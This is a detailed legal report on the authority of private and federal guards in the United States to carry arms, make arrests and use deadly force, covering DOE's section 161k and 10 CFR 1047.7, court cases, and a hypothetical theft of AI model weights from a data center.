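# Legal authority of private and government guards to carry arms and use deadly force

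## What an armed guard needs from the law

Armed guards in the United States protect nuclear weapons sites, power reactors, banks, shops and data centers. Some work for a government agency or one of its contractors, and many more work for private companies. Their powers come from different bodies of law. Federal statutes authorize guards to carry arms at sites owned by the Department of Energy (DOE). Guards at commercial reactors work under a mixture of state law and the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses those plants. A few private employees hold a police commission from a state or city. Nearly all other private guards depend on the ordinary law of the state where they work, which in most respects gives them no more power than any other private person has.

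Companies that build the most advanced AI models now have a reason to care about these differences, because a thief could in principle carry such a model out of a building in a pocket. Whether a guard at the door could lawfully stop the thief depends on several questions that people tend to run together when they ask if a guard "has authority". Four of them need separate answers:

1. **Weapon.** May this guard possess this particular weapon at this place?
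2. **Detention.** May the guard hold or arrest a person, and on what grounds?
3. **Deadly force.** When may the guard use force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily harm?
4. **Liability.** If somebody dies or suffers an injury, who answers for it, in a criminal court or in a suit for money?

The law treats working as a guard, carrying a gun, making an arrest and using deadly force separately, and authority to do one does not imply authority to do another. In California, a registered guard needs a separate firearm permit to carry a gun, according to the *Powers to Arrest and Appropriate Use of Force Training Manual* (2023) from the Bureau of Security and Investigative Services, which licenses guards. The permit does not expand the guard's power of arrest, which is the same as any private person's. Broadly, a guard may arrest someone for a misdemeanor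 the guard saw, or for a felony the guard has reasonable cause to believe the person committed. Neither the permit nor the power of arrest makes it lawful to shoot a thief, because deadly force is lawful only to protect lives. The manual's example of excessive force is a guard who fires at a suspect to protect personal property. A guard with a firearm permit who sees a stranger walk off with the company's laptops may therefore arrest the thief, but would commit a crime by firing.

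All four questions came up in a shooting at a San Francisco Walgreens on April 27, 2023. The District Attorney's *Declination of Charges Report into the Death of Banko Brown* (2023) describes how a private guard tried to stop Brown from leaving with unpaid goods. The guard was lawfully armed, and his employer, a security contractor, had recently ordered its guards to go "hands-on" to recover merchandise. The two men fought, and the guard later told police that Brown had repeatedly threatened to stab him. The guard let Brown up, stepped back, drew his pistol and pointed it at the floor. Brown picked up the bag, headed for the exit, then turned and lunged toward the guard, who fired once and killed him. Police found no knife. The guard said he drew the gun because he feared for his safety, not because of the stolen items. His legal position depended on that distinction, because the theft alone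 could not have excused the shot. The prosecutor concluded that the evidence did not support criminal charges.

A guard who carries a gun without a permit commits an offense, but in most states, shooting someone to save a life is not murder merely because the guard lacked a permit.

### Who judges a killing

A guard who kills an intruder has committed a homicide, which in the United States is ordinarily handled by the state where it happens. Even if the guard has a badge, the state legislature defines the crime, a local or state prosecutor decides whether to charge it, and a jury applies that state's rules on self-defense.

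Federal law displaces state law in a few situations. On some federal land, a federal murder statute applies. A state also cannot punish a federal officer for an act that federal law authorized and the officer reasonably thought necessary. The Supreme Court established this in *In re Neagle* (1890), which freed a deputy US marshal whom California had jailed for shooting a man who attacked a justice of the Court. Congress can also override state law by statute (preemption), and has partly done so for guards at nuclear sites. A private company's guard on ordinary commercial land starts with none of these protections.

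That guard instead has justification, a legal defense that makes an otherwise criminal use of force lawful. Self-defense is the most familiar kind. As the Bureau of Security and Investigative Services summarizes the California rule, the person who used force must have reasonably believed that they were in imminent danger of death or bodily injury and that immediate force was necessary to meet the danger, and must have used no more force than was reasonably necessary. "Imminent" means present or immediate, so a harm that might occur in the future does not qualify.

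An agency can issue a permit in advance, but a prosecutor judges whether a killing was justified only after the death, on the particular facts, and a jury may judge it again. Under the official commentary to the Hawaii Revised Statutes section *Justification a defense; civil remedies unaffected*, the defendant must first point to some credible evidence of justification, which may come from the prosecution's own case. The prosecution must then disprove the justification beyond a reasonable doubt. California puts the same burden on the state, which helps explain the decision in the Walgreens case. A prosecutor there would have had to persuade twelve jurors that the guard's fear was not genuine or not reasonable, when the video showed a lunge and only one survivor could describe the history of threats.

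### Why the employer may still pay

A family can still sue after a prosecutor declines to charge a guard or a jury acquits one. In 2014 five guards held McKenzie Cochran, aged 25, to the floor of a shopping mall near Detroit while he said repeatedly that he could not breathe, and he died of asphyxiation. The county prosecutor declined to charge anyone. Michigan's attorney general reopened the case in 2021, and in August 2024 a jury took about an hour to acquit three of the guards of involuntary manslaughter, as the Associated Press reported in *3 Detroit-area mall guards not guilty of involuntary manslaughter in man’s death* (2024). A fourth guard had pleaded guilty a week earlier. The family had settled a civil suit against the security company before the state brought charges, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *'Joy and hope' felt by family of man who died*. The family's lawyer recalled that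 the county prosecutor who declined to charge the guards had told him he would have a good civil suit.

This is partly because the standards of proof differ. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas in most states a plaintiff who alleges negligent security needs to show it to a probability of 51%, according to PropertyCasualty360's *The rising threat of negligent security claims* (2023). The two courts may also examine different things. Hawaii's statute expressly preserves civil suits over conduct that the criminal law treats as justified. The commentary on the Hawaii Revised Statutes explains that criminal liability there depends on what the defendant actually believed, while unreasonable conduct can be enough for a civil judgment. A guard in Hawaii who honestly but carelessly misread a gesture could therefore be acquitted and still lose a civil suit.

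Nebraska does not leave that gap. Its Revised Statutes, under *Justification an affirmative defense; available in certain civil actions*, bar recovery in civil actions for assault and battery or intentional wrongful death when a justification defense succeeds. This gives valuable protection to a guard who fires deliberately and with good reason. It less clearly protects the company, because the provision does not list suits over careless hiring or training.

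An employer is liable for wrongs that its guards commit in the course of their work, and separately for its own failings in choosing, training and instructing them. Plaintiffs tend to allege careless hiring and training. FindLaw's *Man beaten by security guard wins $58M* describes a California case in which a guard beat a man with a metal baton that he had no permit to carry. Police never charged the guard because they lacked independent witnesses, and he disappeared before the civil trial. The security firm was held directly liable for hiring an unlicensed and untrained guard.

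The owner of the property can also be sued, even if it hired a contractor to supply the guards. In 2021 a guard shot and killed Freddy Nelson in his truck at a Portland shopping center. An OPB investigation, recounted in *Family of man killed by Portland security guard files $25 million lawsuit* (2021), found that the guard's firm advertised only armed security, but that he and two other employees had no license to carry a gun. Nelson's widow sued the guard, the security firm and the company that managed the property. According to LexisNexis' trial summary, *Nelson v. TMT Development Co., et al*, she claimed that the firm had trained its guards inadequately and that the manager's "zero tolerance" policy toward trespassers encouraged them to use more force than they needed. The manager blamed the guard and the firm. In September 2024 the jury awarded her $21.25 million, of which LexisNexis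 lists $1.25 million as punitive damages.

Brown's family has made a similar argument about the order to go "hands-on". They sued over his death, alleging negligence, as KTVU reported in *Family of Banko Brown files wrongful death suit against Walgreens, security company*. Their lawyer told KQED that the two companies had ordered their guards to be more aggressive. However a court rules on that claim, an owner's instructions to its guards become evidence once somebody dies. An owner that gives no instructions and posts no guards can still be sued, since the negligent-security suits that PropertyCasualty360 discussed come from victims of crimes that the owner should have foreseen and prevented.

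### Observing and responding

Fear of such suits is one reason most private guards have a limited job. California's manual gives the example of a guard patrolling a factory at two in the morning who sees two armed adults enter the stock room. The guard should call the police, then observe and report. The Bureau of Security and Investigative Services treats this as the normal role. Guards prevent crime by being visible and, if that fails, they watch, remember and report by telephone. Employers may ask for more, within the law on arrests by private persons, but some must ask for less. California's "proprietary private security officers", who work directly for one business and guard only that business, may not carry a firearm or even pepper spray.

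Members of an armed response force train and equip themselves to stop an armed attack without waiting for police. A shop guard with a pistol is an armed guard but not part of such a force. At the factory, a response force would move toward the stock room, and it would need weapons that match the attackers', enough people on shift to fight, and rules of force that its members have rehearsed. DOE sites and some nuclear plants have these forces.

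Giving guards a more active job does not give them more legal power. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department policy *Detentions and Arrests / Use of Force* describes two grades of civilian guard that the department employs on county property. Security assistants deter by their presence and report what they see, while security officers also pursue and detain offenders. Both have only a private person's authority to arrest.

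The same difficulty becomes acute for an armed response force under ordinary state law. The right to defend oneself or others suits a guard who has come under attack, but it is a poor basis for an order to hold a door against an intruder who has not yet threatened anyone, or to keep an intruder from leaving. A response force that can shoot only when someone's life is in danger can protect a building's staff quite well, but it is much less clear whether it can protect an object inside the building.

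### Model weights and the test case

For an AI company, the object to guard is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training a model is expensive, and anyone who copies its weights can run it without repeating the training. RAND, a US policy research institute, calls the weights the crown jewels of an AI organization and warns that a thief would gain a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them. A portable drive can hold the weights of a large model. Weights are mostly stored in data centers, and sometimes on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. Network intrusion is the more familiar way to steal them, but *Picking AI's brain*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, includes unauthorized physical access in its list of methods. Unlike recovering a stolen diamond, recovering a stolen drive a day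 later may not undo the theft, because the thief can copy its contents in the meantime.

Owners have some grounds for taking the physical threat seriously. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that AI data centers are likely to be attractive targets for theft or sabotage by China and Russia. A report that TIME covered in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* concluded that neither existing data centers nor the AI laboratories could protect model weights from attackers with a state's resources. In March 2026 drones struck Amazon's data centers in the Middle East, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). The strikes knocked out service but involved no theft, so they are weak evidence about the risk of burglary. The same article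 reports that owners largely decide how to protect these buildings, and that as of April 2026 the federal government had given no sign of wanting new security requirements for them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is among the proposals for stronger buildings, but stronger buildings would not change a guard's legal authority.

In a hypothetical case, an intruder leaves a private data center at night with a storage device that holds a readable copy of a frontier model's weights. The guard knows what the device contains. The intruder is unarmed and threatens nobody. The guard may be able to make an arrest and use moderate force to do it. But if the intruder breaks free and runs for the fence, and only shooting the intruder would stop the device from leaving, the guard cannot rely on self-defense, because nobody on the site is in danger. A stolen model could do very great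 damage to other people next month, but the California definition of "imminent" excludes that sort of future harm. The guard would need another rule that permits deadly force to protect this kind of property or to stop this kind of thief, and only some guards in the United States have anything like it.

In the second version the intruder is armed and fires at the guard. Self-defense law allows almost anyone to respond with proportionate force, whoever employs them. The harder questions are whether the guard may lawfully have a rifle, only a pistol, or no gun at all, and who is liable if a bullet hits a bystander. If the intruder fires once, drops the gun and runs with the device, the guard is back within seconds in something close to the first version, but now has reason to believe that the person running away is dangerous.

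## Firearms and arrest powers of Department of Energy guards

Many of the guards at the US government's nuclear weapons sites and national laboratories work for private companies, but they carry guns and make arrests under federal law. Both powers come from section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the statute that governs nuclear weapons, materials and reactors. The Department of Energy calls anyone it has authorized to carry firearms under that section a protective force officer, whether the person works for the government or for a contractor.

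Under section 161k, anyone whom the Department of Energy authorizes to carry firearms may also make certain arrests, whereas a California firearm permit does not change a guard's arrest powers. Section 161k covers only a narrow range of arrests, and the range is narrower for contractors' guards than for federal employees.

### Who may carry a firearm

Congress wrote section 161k for the Atomic Energy Commission, which it abolished in the 1970s. DOE and the NRC now hold the authority it grants, although the text, in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, still refers to the "Commission". Each agency may authorize its members, officers and employees to carry firearms if it deems this necessary "in the interest of the common defense and security". The authority applies only while they are performing official duties, so it does not cover guns at home.

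Section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act lets DOE arm guards when it deems this necessary in the interest of the common defense and security, and DOE can easily make that finding. The Act defines the phrase as the common defense and security of the United States, which adds very little, and section 161k does not require DOE to hold a hearing or publish its reasons. Section 161k also does not mention nuclear material. DOE's own rules on arrest and force apply to guards who protect nuclear weapons, special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), classified matter, nuclear facilities and related property, but the statutory test is about national defense and could in principle cover guards who protect other things.

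Contractors' guards must meet further conditions. Their employer must be a contractor or subcontractor of the agency, not merely an NRC licensee. They must be protecting property "under the jurisdiction of the United States" that is at a facility "owned by or contracted to the United States", or on its way to or from one. The government therefore need not own the building. A laboratory that a company owns and runs under a federal contract might qualify, but section 161k does not define "contracted to", and it is unclear how slight a contract would be enough. Anyone trying to use section 161k for a private AI site would have to deal with that uncertainty.

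Section 161k also does not expressly mention state gun laws, unlike the later section 161A, which lets the NRC exempt guards at licensed plants from many of them. Even so, a state that prosecuted a protective force officer for carrying a weapon as DOE had authorized would probably lose, for much the same reason that California lost in *Neagle*.

### How contractors' guards came under the statute

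The Atomic Energy Commission relied on private companies to run its plants and laboratories, and DOE still does. Congress authorized arming contractors' guards as well as federal employees. Otherwise, the Commission would have needed a federal guard force at each site or would have had to leave contractors' guards to state law. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code record no change to the paragraph granting this authority between the 1954 act and 1981, so it must have covered contractors' guards from the start.

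For those 27 years the paragraph let guards carry guns but gave them no power to arrest anyone. To arrest a thief, a guard had to rely on another law, such as the state's rules on citizen's arrest (an arrest by a person without police powers). Congress added the arrest power in December 1981.

Congress amended the paragraph again in November 1986, both widening and narrowing the guards' authority. The text had covered only employees of "contractors". Congress added subcontractors "at any tier", which matters where the company that operates a laboratory hires a security firm to guard it. It added property in transit. It also replaced "owned by the United States" with "under the jurisdiction of the United States", so that a contractor's guard could carry a gun to protect property that the government controls but does not own.

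Congress limited where contractors' guards could make arrests and required the Secretary of Energy to issue guidelines approved by the Attorney General. The notes, which run to December 2022, show no later change to the paragraph.

### Which crimes justify an arrest

Section 161k lets an armed guard arrest a person without a warrant for any federal offense committed in the guard's presence, and for any federal felony if the guard has reasonable ground to believe that the person committed it or is committing it. But guards may use this power only to enforce laws about US property in the custody of DOE, the NRC or their contractors, or to enforce the criminal provisions of the Atomic Energy Act.

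*Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* (10 CFR Part 1047) lists the only offenses for which Department of Energy (DOE) guards may make arrests under this authority. The property felonies include arson, sabotage, the use of explosives, theft of or damage to government property, and the removal or concealment of government records. These property crimes count only if they involve US property in the custody of DOE or its contractors. The Atomic Energy Act felonies include the unlawful communication or receipt of Restricted Data, the legal category for secret information about nuclear weapons and materials. The misdemeanors include trespassing on a DOE installation and photographing one.

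Under section 161k, a guard may arrest someone for a felony on reasonable grounds without having seen it, but must have witnessed a misdemeanor. Theft of valuable government property is a felony, so if a costly government instrument is missing from a national laboratory and a technician describes the man who took it, a guard may arrest a man who fits the description if the grounds are reasonable. If the technician instead reports that a visitor photographed a restricted building an hour ago, the guard cannot arrest the visitor under section 161k, because that is a misdemeanor the guard did not witness. Trespass is a useful ground for arrest because a guard who finds a trespasser still inside the fence is witnessing the offense.

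The rule's list treats theft of, or damage to, government property as a felony above $100, but Congress has since raised the threshold for both offenses to $1,000. A guard who arrests someone for an unwitnessed theft of a $400 tool would be following the printed rule but exceeding the authority granted by the statute, which prevails over the rule and allows an arrest for an unwitnessed crime only if the crime is a felony.

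The list omits several federal crimes that fit the theft of an AI model, including theft of trade secrets, computer intrusion and the main espionage offenses. If the intruder in the earlier hypothetical broke into a DOE laboratory and left with a government storage device, the guard could make an arrest for trespass and for stealing the device. But if an employee with a valid badge copied a privately owned model from the laboratory's computers onto a personal drive, there might be no trespass and no theft of US property. Even for government-owned files, courts have disagreed about whether copying information without taking an object counts as theft under the government-property statute.

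The 1986 change in wording contributes to a gap between the power to carry firearms and the power to arrest. A contractor's guard may carry a gun to protect property "under the jurisdiction" of the United States, but except for Atomic Energy Act crimes, the arrest power still requires that the crime involve "the property of the United States". On a natural reading, a guard can therefore lawfully carry a rifle to protect an object the United States does not own, yet have no power under section 161k to arrest someone who steals it.

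### Where a contractor's guard may make an arrest

An employee of a contractor or subcontractor may arrest a person under section 161k only when that person "is within, or in direct flight from, the area of such offense". A contractor's guard who chases a thief through the gate may arrest him on the public road, but may not use this authority if he recognizes the thief in a supermarket the next morning. This limit does not apply to a federal protective force officer, who could arrest the thief for the felony later if the arrest was part of the officer's official duties.

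Part 1047 does not repeat the limit, so a contractor who trained guards from the regulation alone would get the law wrong. The limit is probably missing because the rule is older. The source note in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* (1985) gives a date of July 31, 1985, more than a year before Congress added the limit. DOE did not add it to the rule when it amended the rule in 2015.

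### Making the arrest and handing over the suspect

When making an arrest, a protective force officer should announce his or her authority and tell the person they are under arrest, unless this would be useless or dangerous. The officer may search the person, and the area within the person's reach, for weapons and evidence. The officer must then give Miranda warnings about the right against self-incrimination, and may delay them only while there is danger.

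After an arrest, the Code of Federal Regulations directs officers to transfer the suspect to US marshals, the FBI or local police as soon as practicable. Until then, officers should not question the suspect or ask for a signed statement unless there is a security or safety reason (the rule's example is finding a bomb) or the investigators have authorized it.

Department of Energy guards may use reasonable and necessary physical force to make an arrest, to prevent an escape, or to defend themselves or others against force that they believe the suspect is using or about to use. Verbal abuse alone never justifies force. A separate, stricter rule governs deadly force, but it allows guards to shoot to stop some thefts of nuclear weapons and material.

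### When the crime is not on the list

Guards at DOE sites also encounter ordinary crimes, such as drunk driving on a site road or a fight between workers. Section 161k gives them no power to arrest for state crimes or for federal crimes that are not on the list. They should normally leave those arrests to the police, the FBI or the marshals. Part 1047 recognizes three exceptions: guards may make a citizen's arrest if state law allows it, act as state peace officers if the state has given them that status, or act under a deputation from the US Marshals Service or another federal law enforcement agency.

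A contractor's guard who makes a citizen's arrest acts under the ordinary state law that governs a shop's guards. The guard can do this because the arrest power in section 161k adds to any power the guard has under other laws. Deputation gives firmer authority, but another agency has to grant it.

On some federal land, the Assimilative Crimes Act turns a state crime into a federal one where Congress has not already made the conduct a crime. The resulting offense is still not on DOE's list, and part 1047 does not settle whether a guard may make the arrest, leaving guidance to DOE's local lawyers.

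### The 2015 rule on assaulting officers

On April 29, 2015, DOE added assaulting a federal officer, as either a felony or a misdemeanor, to the list of crimes for which its guards may make arrests. The change took effect immediately and gave this power only to protective force officers who are federal employees. The offense also includes forcibly resisting, impeding or intimidating an officer at work. DOE explained in the Federal Register (2015) that federal officers needed to be able to deal at once with people who obstructed them while they protected government property. It skipped the usual public comment period because of the risk to shipments of nuclear weapons, components and special nuclear material.

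The explanation makes sense for shipments. Someone might block the road and shove an agent escorting a warhead without damaging or stealing anything, and under the old list it could be hard to name a crime for which the agent could arrest that person. DOE did not explain in the notice why contractors' guards at fixed sites should lack the same power. If an intruder punches one of these guards, the guard can still arrest the intruder for trespass or use the state's citizen's arrest law, but cannot arrest under section 161k for the punch.

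DOE also made a drafting mistake in the rule. According to the Federal Register notice, DOE was amending the paragraphs that set the standards for felony and misdemeanor arrests to cover the new offense. But the text it printed mentions only the older lists, as does the current text. This probably makes little practical difference, because section 161k itself requires reasonable grounds for a felony arrest and, for a misdemeanor arrest, that the offense occur in the officer's presence.

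### The directive now in force

Statutes and regulations leave much of a guard's work to DOE's internal orders, which bind contractors through their contracts. In August 2021, Hojnacke's *Protective Force Operations* (2021) replaced the guard provisions of the Department of Energy's *Protection Program Operations* (2016), though some descriptions of DOE guards still rely on the 2016 order. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), approved on August 5, 2026 as Order 470.7, cancelled the 2021 order and seven others.

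Cancelling an order does not by itself change a contract, so a contractor remains bound by the older requirements until DOE amends its contract. The 2021 order was replaced with the new one in the contract for Fermilab, the physics laboratory near Chicago, on August 18, 2026. Guards at another site could still lawfully be working under the old order. The Office of Nuclear Energy, the part of DOE responsible for civilian reactor research, also has its own order, *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025). It requires contractors to have written guidance on arming and arrest authority, and DOE did not list it among the orders it cancelled in 2026.

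Order 470.7 is much less detailed than the 2016 order, and its provisions on guards take up less than two pages. DOE said it wanted to replace prescriptive, uniform methods with security that fits the risks at each site. Contractors must follow part 1046 of the energy regulations, which covers training and medical standards, and part 1047, which contains the arrest rules. Each site must write rules of engagement that explain when guards may use deadly force and how they should treat hostile intent. It must also have procedures for pursuing suspects across jurisdictional lines and for the aftermath of a shooting.

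At the Department of Energy, a federal official must approve the rules of engagement, pursuit procedures and shooting procedures, and only the government may accept a security risk. A "designated security authority", who may be a contractor employee, approves firearm modifications in writing and approves the storage of weapons and ammunition. Under federal direction, this person also approves the site analysis used to set the guards' fitness and training requirements. The department requires armed guards, whom it calls security police officers, to show strength, endurance, agility, power and mobility suited to their posts, but the site analysis and the regulations determine the specific tests.

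The Department of Energy has also moved away from central rules on credentials. Under its *Issuance, Control and Use of Badges, Passes and Credentials* (1988), federal employees who needed firearms and arrest authority under section 161k received a special credential and a metal shield like a police badge. The 2016 order had a section on credentials and shields for the federal force. Order 470.7 prescribes neither credentials nor shields for armed guards and calls for each site to design a badge program around its own risks.

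### Similar powers without nuclear material

Congress has given comparable powers to guards who protect crude oil and spacecraft. Guards at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil, which DOE keeps in underground caverns on the Gulf Coast, get their authority from section 661 of the Department of Energy Organization Act (42 U.S.C. 7270a). *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* (10 CFR part 1049, 1991) sets out how they may use it. For NASA, the statutes are 51 U.S.C. 20133 on firearms and 20134 on arrests. All of these provisions cover contractors' guards as well as federal employees.

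| | Section 161k | Petroleum Reserve | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for arming guards | Common defense and security | Protection of the Reserve and people on it | Public interest |
| Crimes that allow arrest | Crimes on DOE's list | Any federal crime | Any federal crime |
| Felony that the guard did not see | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable grounds, and the suspect is in or fleeing the immediate area | Reasonable grounds |
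| Extra limit for contractors' guards | Suspect must be within or in direct flight from the area of the offense | None | None |
| Federal connection | US property or an Atomic Energy Act crime | Duty to protect the Reserve | Guarding federal property under the control of NASA or its contractors |

Guards at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve can arrest people for a wider range of crimes than guards of nuclear weapons can. While on protective duty, a Reserve officer may arrest a person for any federal offense the officer sees them commit, not just for those on a list. Reserve officers have less freedom to shoot than nuclear weapons guards do, because the Reserve's guidelines allow deadly force only to protect people from death or serious injury, not to protect the oil.

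The Reserve's guidelines are also more specific than Order 470.7 about what comes before and after a guard uses a gun. Guards must qualify every six months, by day and by night, with the type of firearm and ammunition they carry on duty. A guard who fails gets remedial training and two more attempts, and loses the authority to carry a gun or make arrests if those fail too. Guards must carry an identification card whenever they are armed. If a guard takes part in a firearms incident, DOE suspends the guard's authority until an investigation ends. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the guidelines are internal and give nobody a right to enforce them in court, so a suspect could not sue merely because a guard broke one.

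The NASA statutes let the agency's Administrator arm a contractor's guards if the Administrator deems it necessary in the public interest, even without a nuclear threat or a finding about national defense. But under all of these laws, a federal official decides which guards may carry guns, and the guards protect something the government owns or controls.

Federal status alone does not authorize guards to carry firearms. Neither section 161k nor section 661 covers DOE's power marketing administrations, which sell electricity from federal dams. In the 2016 order, DOE allowed such offices to arm their security officers only if they complied with the requirements of the jurisdiction where the officers worked.

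## When federal guards may shoot to protect property

Guards at US nuclear weapons sites may, in a few situations, shoot a thief who has hurt nobody and is threatening nobody. Section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Department of Energy (DOE) arm those guards but does not mention deadly force. The permission to shoot comes from a DOE regulation, *Use of deadly force* (10 CFR 1047.7), so DOE rather than Congress chose which objects a guard may kill to protect. The regulation was in force in September 2025, and the security order that DOE approved in August 2026 still requires contractors to follow it.

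### The five circumstances

Only "extreme necessity" can justify deadly force under the regulation. All lesser means must have failed, or the guard must have no reasonable way to use them. This applies even to the theft of a nuclear weapon: a guard who can stop the thief by closing a vehicle barrier may not shoot. Deadly force must also reasonably appear necessary in at least one of five circumstances:

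1. A guard reasonably believes that he or she is in imminent danger of death or serious bodily harm.
2. Someone is committing or about to commit a serious offense against other people that puts them in imminent danger of death or serious bodily harm. DOE's example is the sabotage of an occupied building with explosives.
3. Someone is trying to steal, sabotage or take control of a nuclear weapon or nuclear explosive device.
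4. Someone is trying to steal, sabotage or take control of special nuclear material at a place, or from a shipment, that holds at least a "Category II" quantity.
5. Someone is escaping, and the guard reasonably believes that the person has committed an offense like those above, is using a weapon or explosive to escape, or otherwise poses a significant threat of death or serious bodily harm unless caught without delay.

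The provisions on self-defense and on offenses against other people resemble ordinary state law because they require an imminent danger. The provisions on nuclear weapons and nuclear material do not require the guard to believe that the thief is armed or that anyone is in imminent danger.

DOE sorts special nuclear material into four categories, by quantity and by how readily someone could make a weapon from it, with Category I the most serious. Part 1047 uses "Category II" without defining it, but for the purest forms of plutonium that category begins at a few hundred grams. The threshold applies to the amount the place holds, however much the thief takes. A guard may therefore shoot, if nothing less will work, to stop a thief from taking fifty grams of plutonium out of a vault that holds two kilograms. If the thief takes the same fifty grams from a laboratory that holds no other special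 nuclear material, the nuclear-material provision does not apply.

The escape provision extends the guard's permission to shoot beyond the theft itself, since it covers a person who has already committed the offense. It sets no limit of time or distance. But a contractor's guard loses the power to arrest once the person's direct flight ends, so that guard's permission to shoot presumably ends then too.

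A guard must, if feasible, give a warning before firing, such as an order to halt. The Department of Energy forbids all warning shots, so a guard whose shouted warning is ignored must either hold fire or shoot at the person.

### The fleeing burglar

DOE states in a footnote to the escape provision that it considers the listed offenses to pose a significant threat of death or serious bodily harm. The constitutional case for shooting a fleeing nuclear thief depends on this claim.

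DOE published the regulation on July 31, 1985, four months after the Supreme Court decided *Tennessee v. Garner*. A Memphis police officer had chased Edward Garner, aged 15, across the back yard of a house Garner had just burgled. The officer was reasonably sure Garner was unarmed, but shot him as he climbed a fence, because he would otherwise have escaped. Garner had taken ten dollars and a purse. Tennessee law let police use all necessary means to arrest a fleeing felon.

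The Court held that killing a suspect is a seizure, which the Fourth Amendment requires to be reasonable, and that an officer may not kill one merely to prevent an escape. The officer must have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious physical injury to the officer or others, and must give a warning if feasible. DOE's wording follows this standard closely, and the footnote supplies the required finding of danger, which would otherwise be missing in a case of theft.

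An agency cannot make an offense dangerous by declaring it so. The Court rejected the argument by Tennessee's defenders that burglary is inherently dangerous, partly because statistics showed violence in only 3.8% of household burglaries. DOE has a far stronger argument that stealing nuclear weapons or substantial quantities of plutonium is dangerous, because a successful theft could lead to thousands of deaths.

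It is harder to say how soon the danger must arrive. In *Garner*, the Court wrote of an "immediate" threat to the officer but only of a "threat" to others, which could include later harm. *Graham v. Connor* (1989) leaves less room for that reading. The Court held that force by officers must be objectively reasonable, judged from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and without hindsight. The Department of Justice's policy on force (2022) quotes the factors the Court named: the severity of the crime, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the suspect is resisting or fleeing.

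The severity of nuclear theft weighs very strongly in favor of shooting, as does flight if the thief is escaping. Immediacy weighs less strongly, because the thief would need time to turn stolen plutonium into a weapon. The factors are not a checklist, however, and a court would probably uphold a shot that was the last chance to keep the material from leaving. It would be less likely to uphold the shot if helicopters and police were already following the thief, and the guard would then also struggle to show extreme necessity.

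### Classified weights at a DOE site

Suppose the government owns the model weights in the earlier hypothetical, and DOE has classified them and keeps them in one of its laboratories. An unarmed intruder runs for the fence with a readable copy, and the guard knows it.

The regulation covers guards who protect classified matter, but protecting classified matter is not one of the five circumstances that justify deadly force. DOE therefore expects guards to carry guns to protect secrets but does not permit them to shoot for that reason alone. This gap affects nuclear secrets as much as AI. A guard may shoot to stop a thief from leaving with enough plutonium for a bomb, but has no comparable permission if the thief is carrying the bomb's design.

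The guard's best argument would rest on the end of the escape provision, which covers someone who "otherwise indicates" that he or she poses a significant threat to others unless caught without delay. The provision does not require an imminent threat, and the thief could copy the weights within hours, which fits the need to act without delay. But the threat must come from the fleeing person, and this intruder has shown no sign of wanting to hurt anyone. DOE also listed the thefts it considers dangerous in themselves, and theft of weights is not among them. If stealing a dangerous object were enough to satisfy the general language, DOE would not have needed to list nuclear weapons and material. A laboratory that trained its guards to rely on this argument would put them at serious risk of imprisonment.

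Local instructions could not authorize deadly force to protect classified matter, because the regulation permits deadly force "only" in the listed circumstances. DOE could amend the rule to cover classified matter, or a narrower class of it, but the amended rule would still have to satisfy *Garner* and *Graham*. Until then, the guard can tackle and arrest the intruder.

### Property categories at the Defense Department

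The Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, lets its personnel use deadly force to protect a wider range of property. Its directive *Arming and the Use of Force* (2016, last changed in November 2020) lists three categories of such property.

| Category | Who decides what belongs in it | What deadly force may prevent | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets vital to national security | The President | Actual theft or sabotage | Nuclear weapons; special nuclear material; designated restricted areas containing sensitive codes or special access programs |
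| Inherently dangerous property | The commander on the scene | Actual theft or sabotage | Portable missiles, explosives, chemical agents, dangerous biological agents and toxins |
| National critical infrastructure | The President | Sabotage or destruction | Public utilities vital to health or safety |

Information can qualify for this protection. The Defense Department's examples include nuclear weapons and special access programs, which are classified programs with tighter controls than usual. The President may also designate property that the department does not own. However valuable or secret the property is, the President must first determine that its theft or sabotage would seriously jeopardize a defense mission and put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

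The designation must also exist before the theft, so a sentry cannot decide during a chase that a drive is vital to national security. The Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 5500.37* (2019) requires these assets to be specifically designated and senior officials to keep current lists of them.

A commander on the scene has more freedom with inherently dangerous property, which the department defines as property that would create an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm in unauthorized hands. The department's examples are all weapons or hazardous materials. A commander could argue that a dangerous model meets the definition, but would have to explain why possession alone makes harm imminent.

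That explanation is a little easier to give under military rules than under California law, where "imminent" means present or immediate. The Department of Defense describes imminence as a level of certainty that something is ready to happen, which depends more on circumstances than on a fixed period. Under the military definition, a threat might be imminent if a thief were about to hand a weapon-design model to a group that had announced an attack, but it would not be if the thief wanted to sell the model to a competitor.

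The directive also allows personnel to shoot a fleeing person only if there is probable cause to believe both that the person's offense involved inflicting or threatening serious injury or death and that the escape would pose an actual or imminent threat to people nearby. DOE's escape provision requires only one such ground. Olay's *Hegseth authorizes off-duty service members to carry private firearms on installations* (April 2026) describes a memorandum on private guns carried off duty, which does not deal with these categories.

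### Why information is a harder case than plutonium

The argument for letting guards shoot a plutonium thief is that the theft is an early stage of an attack, so the shot defends lives rather than property. The stolen material could kill a great many people, who would have no chance to defend themselves because nobody would know where it had gone. The guard may have the last good opportunity to protect them.

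Part of this argument also applies to a dangerous AI model. Someone who steals a model may not be able to cause harm right away, but that does not defeat the argument, since someone who steals plutonium also has to build something first. Stolen information is also harder to recover, because police can weigh seized plutonium to check whether any is missing but cannot tell from a seized drive how many copies exist.

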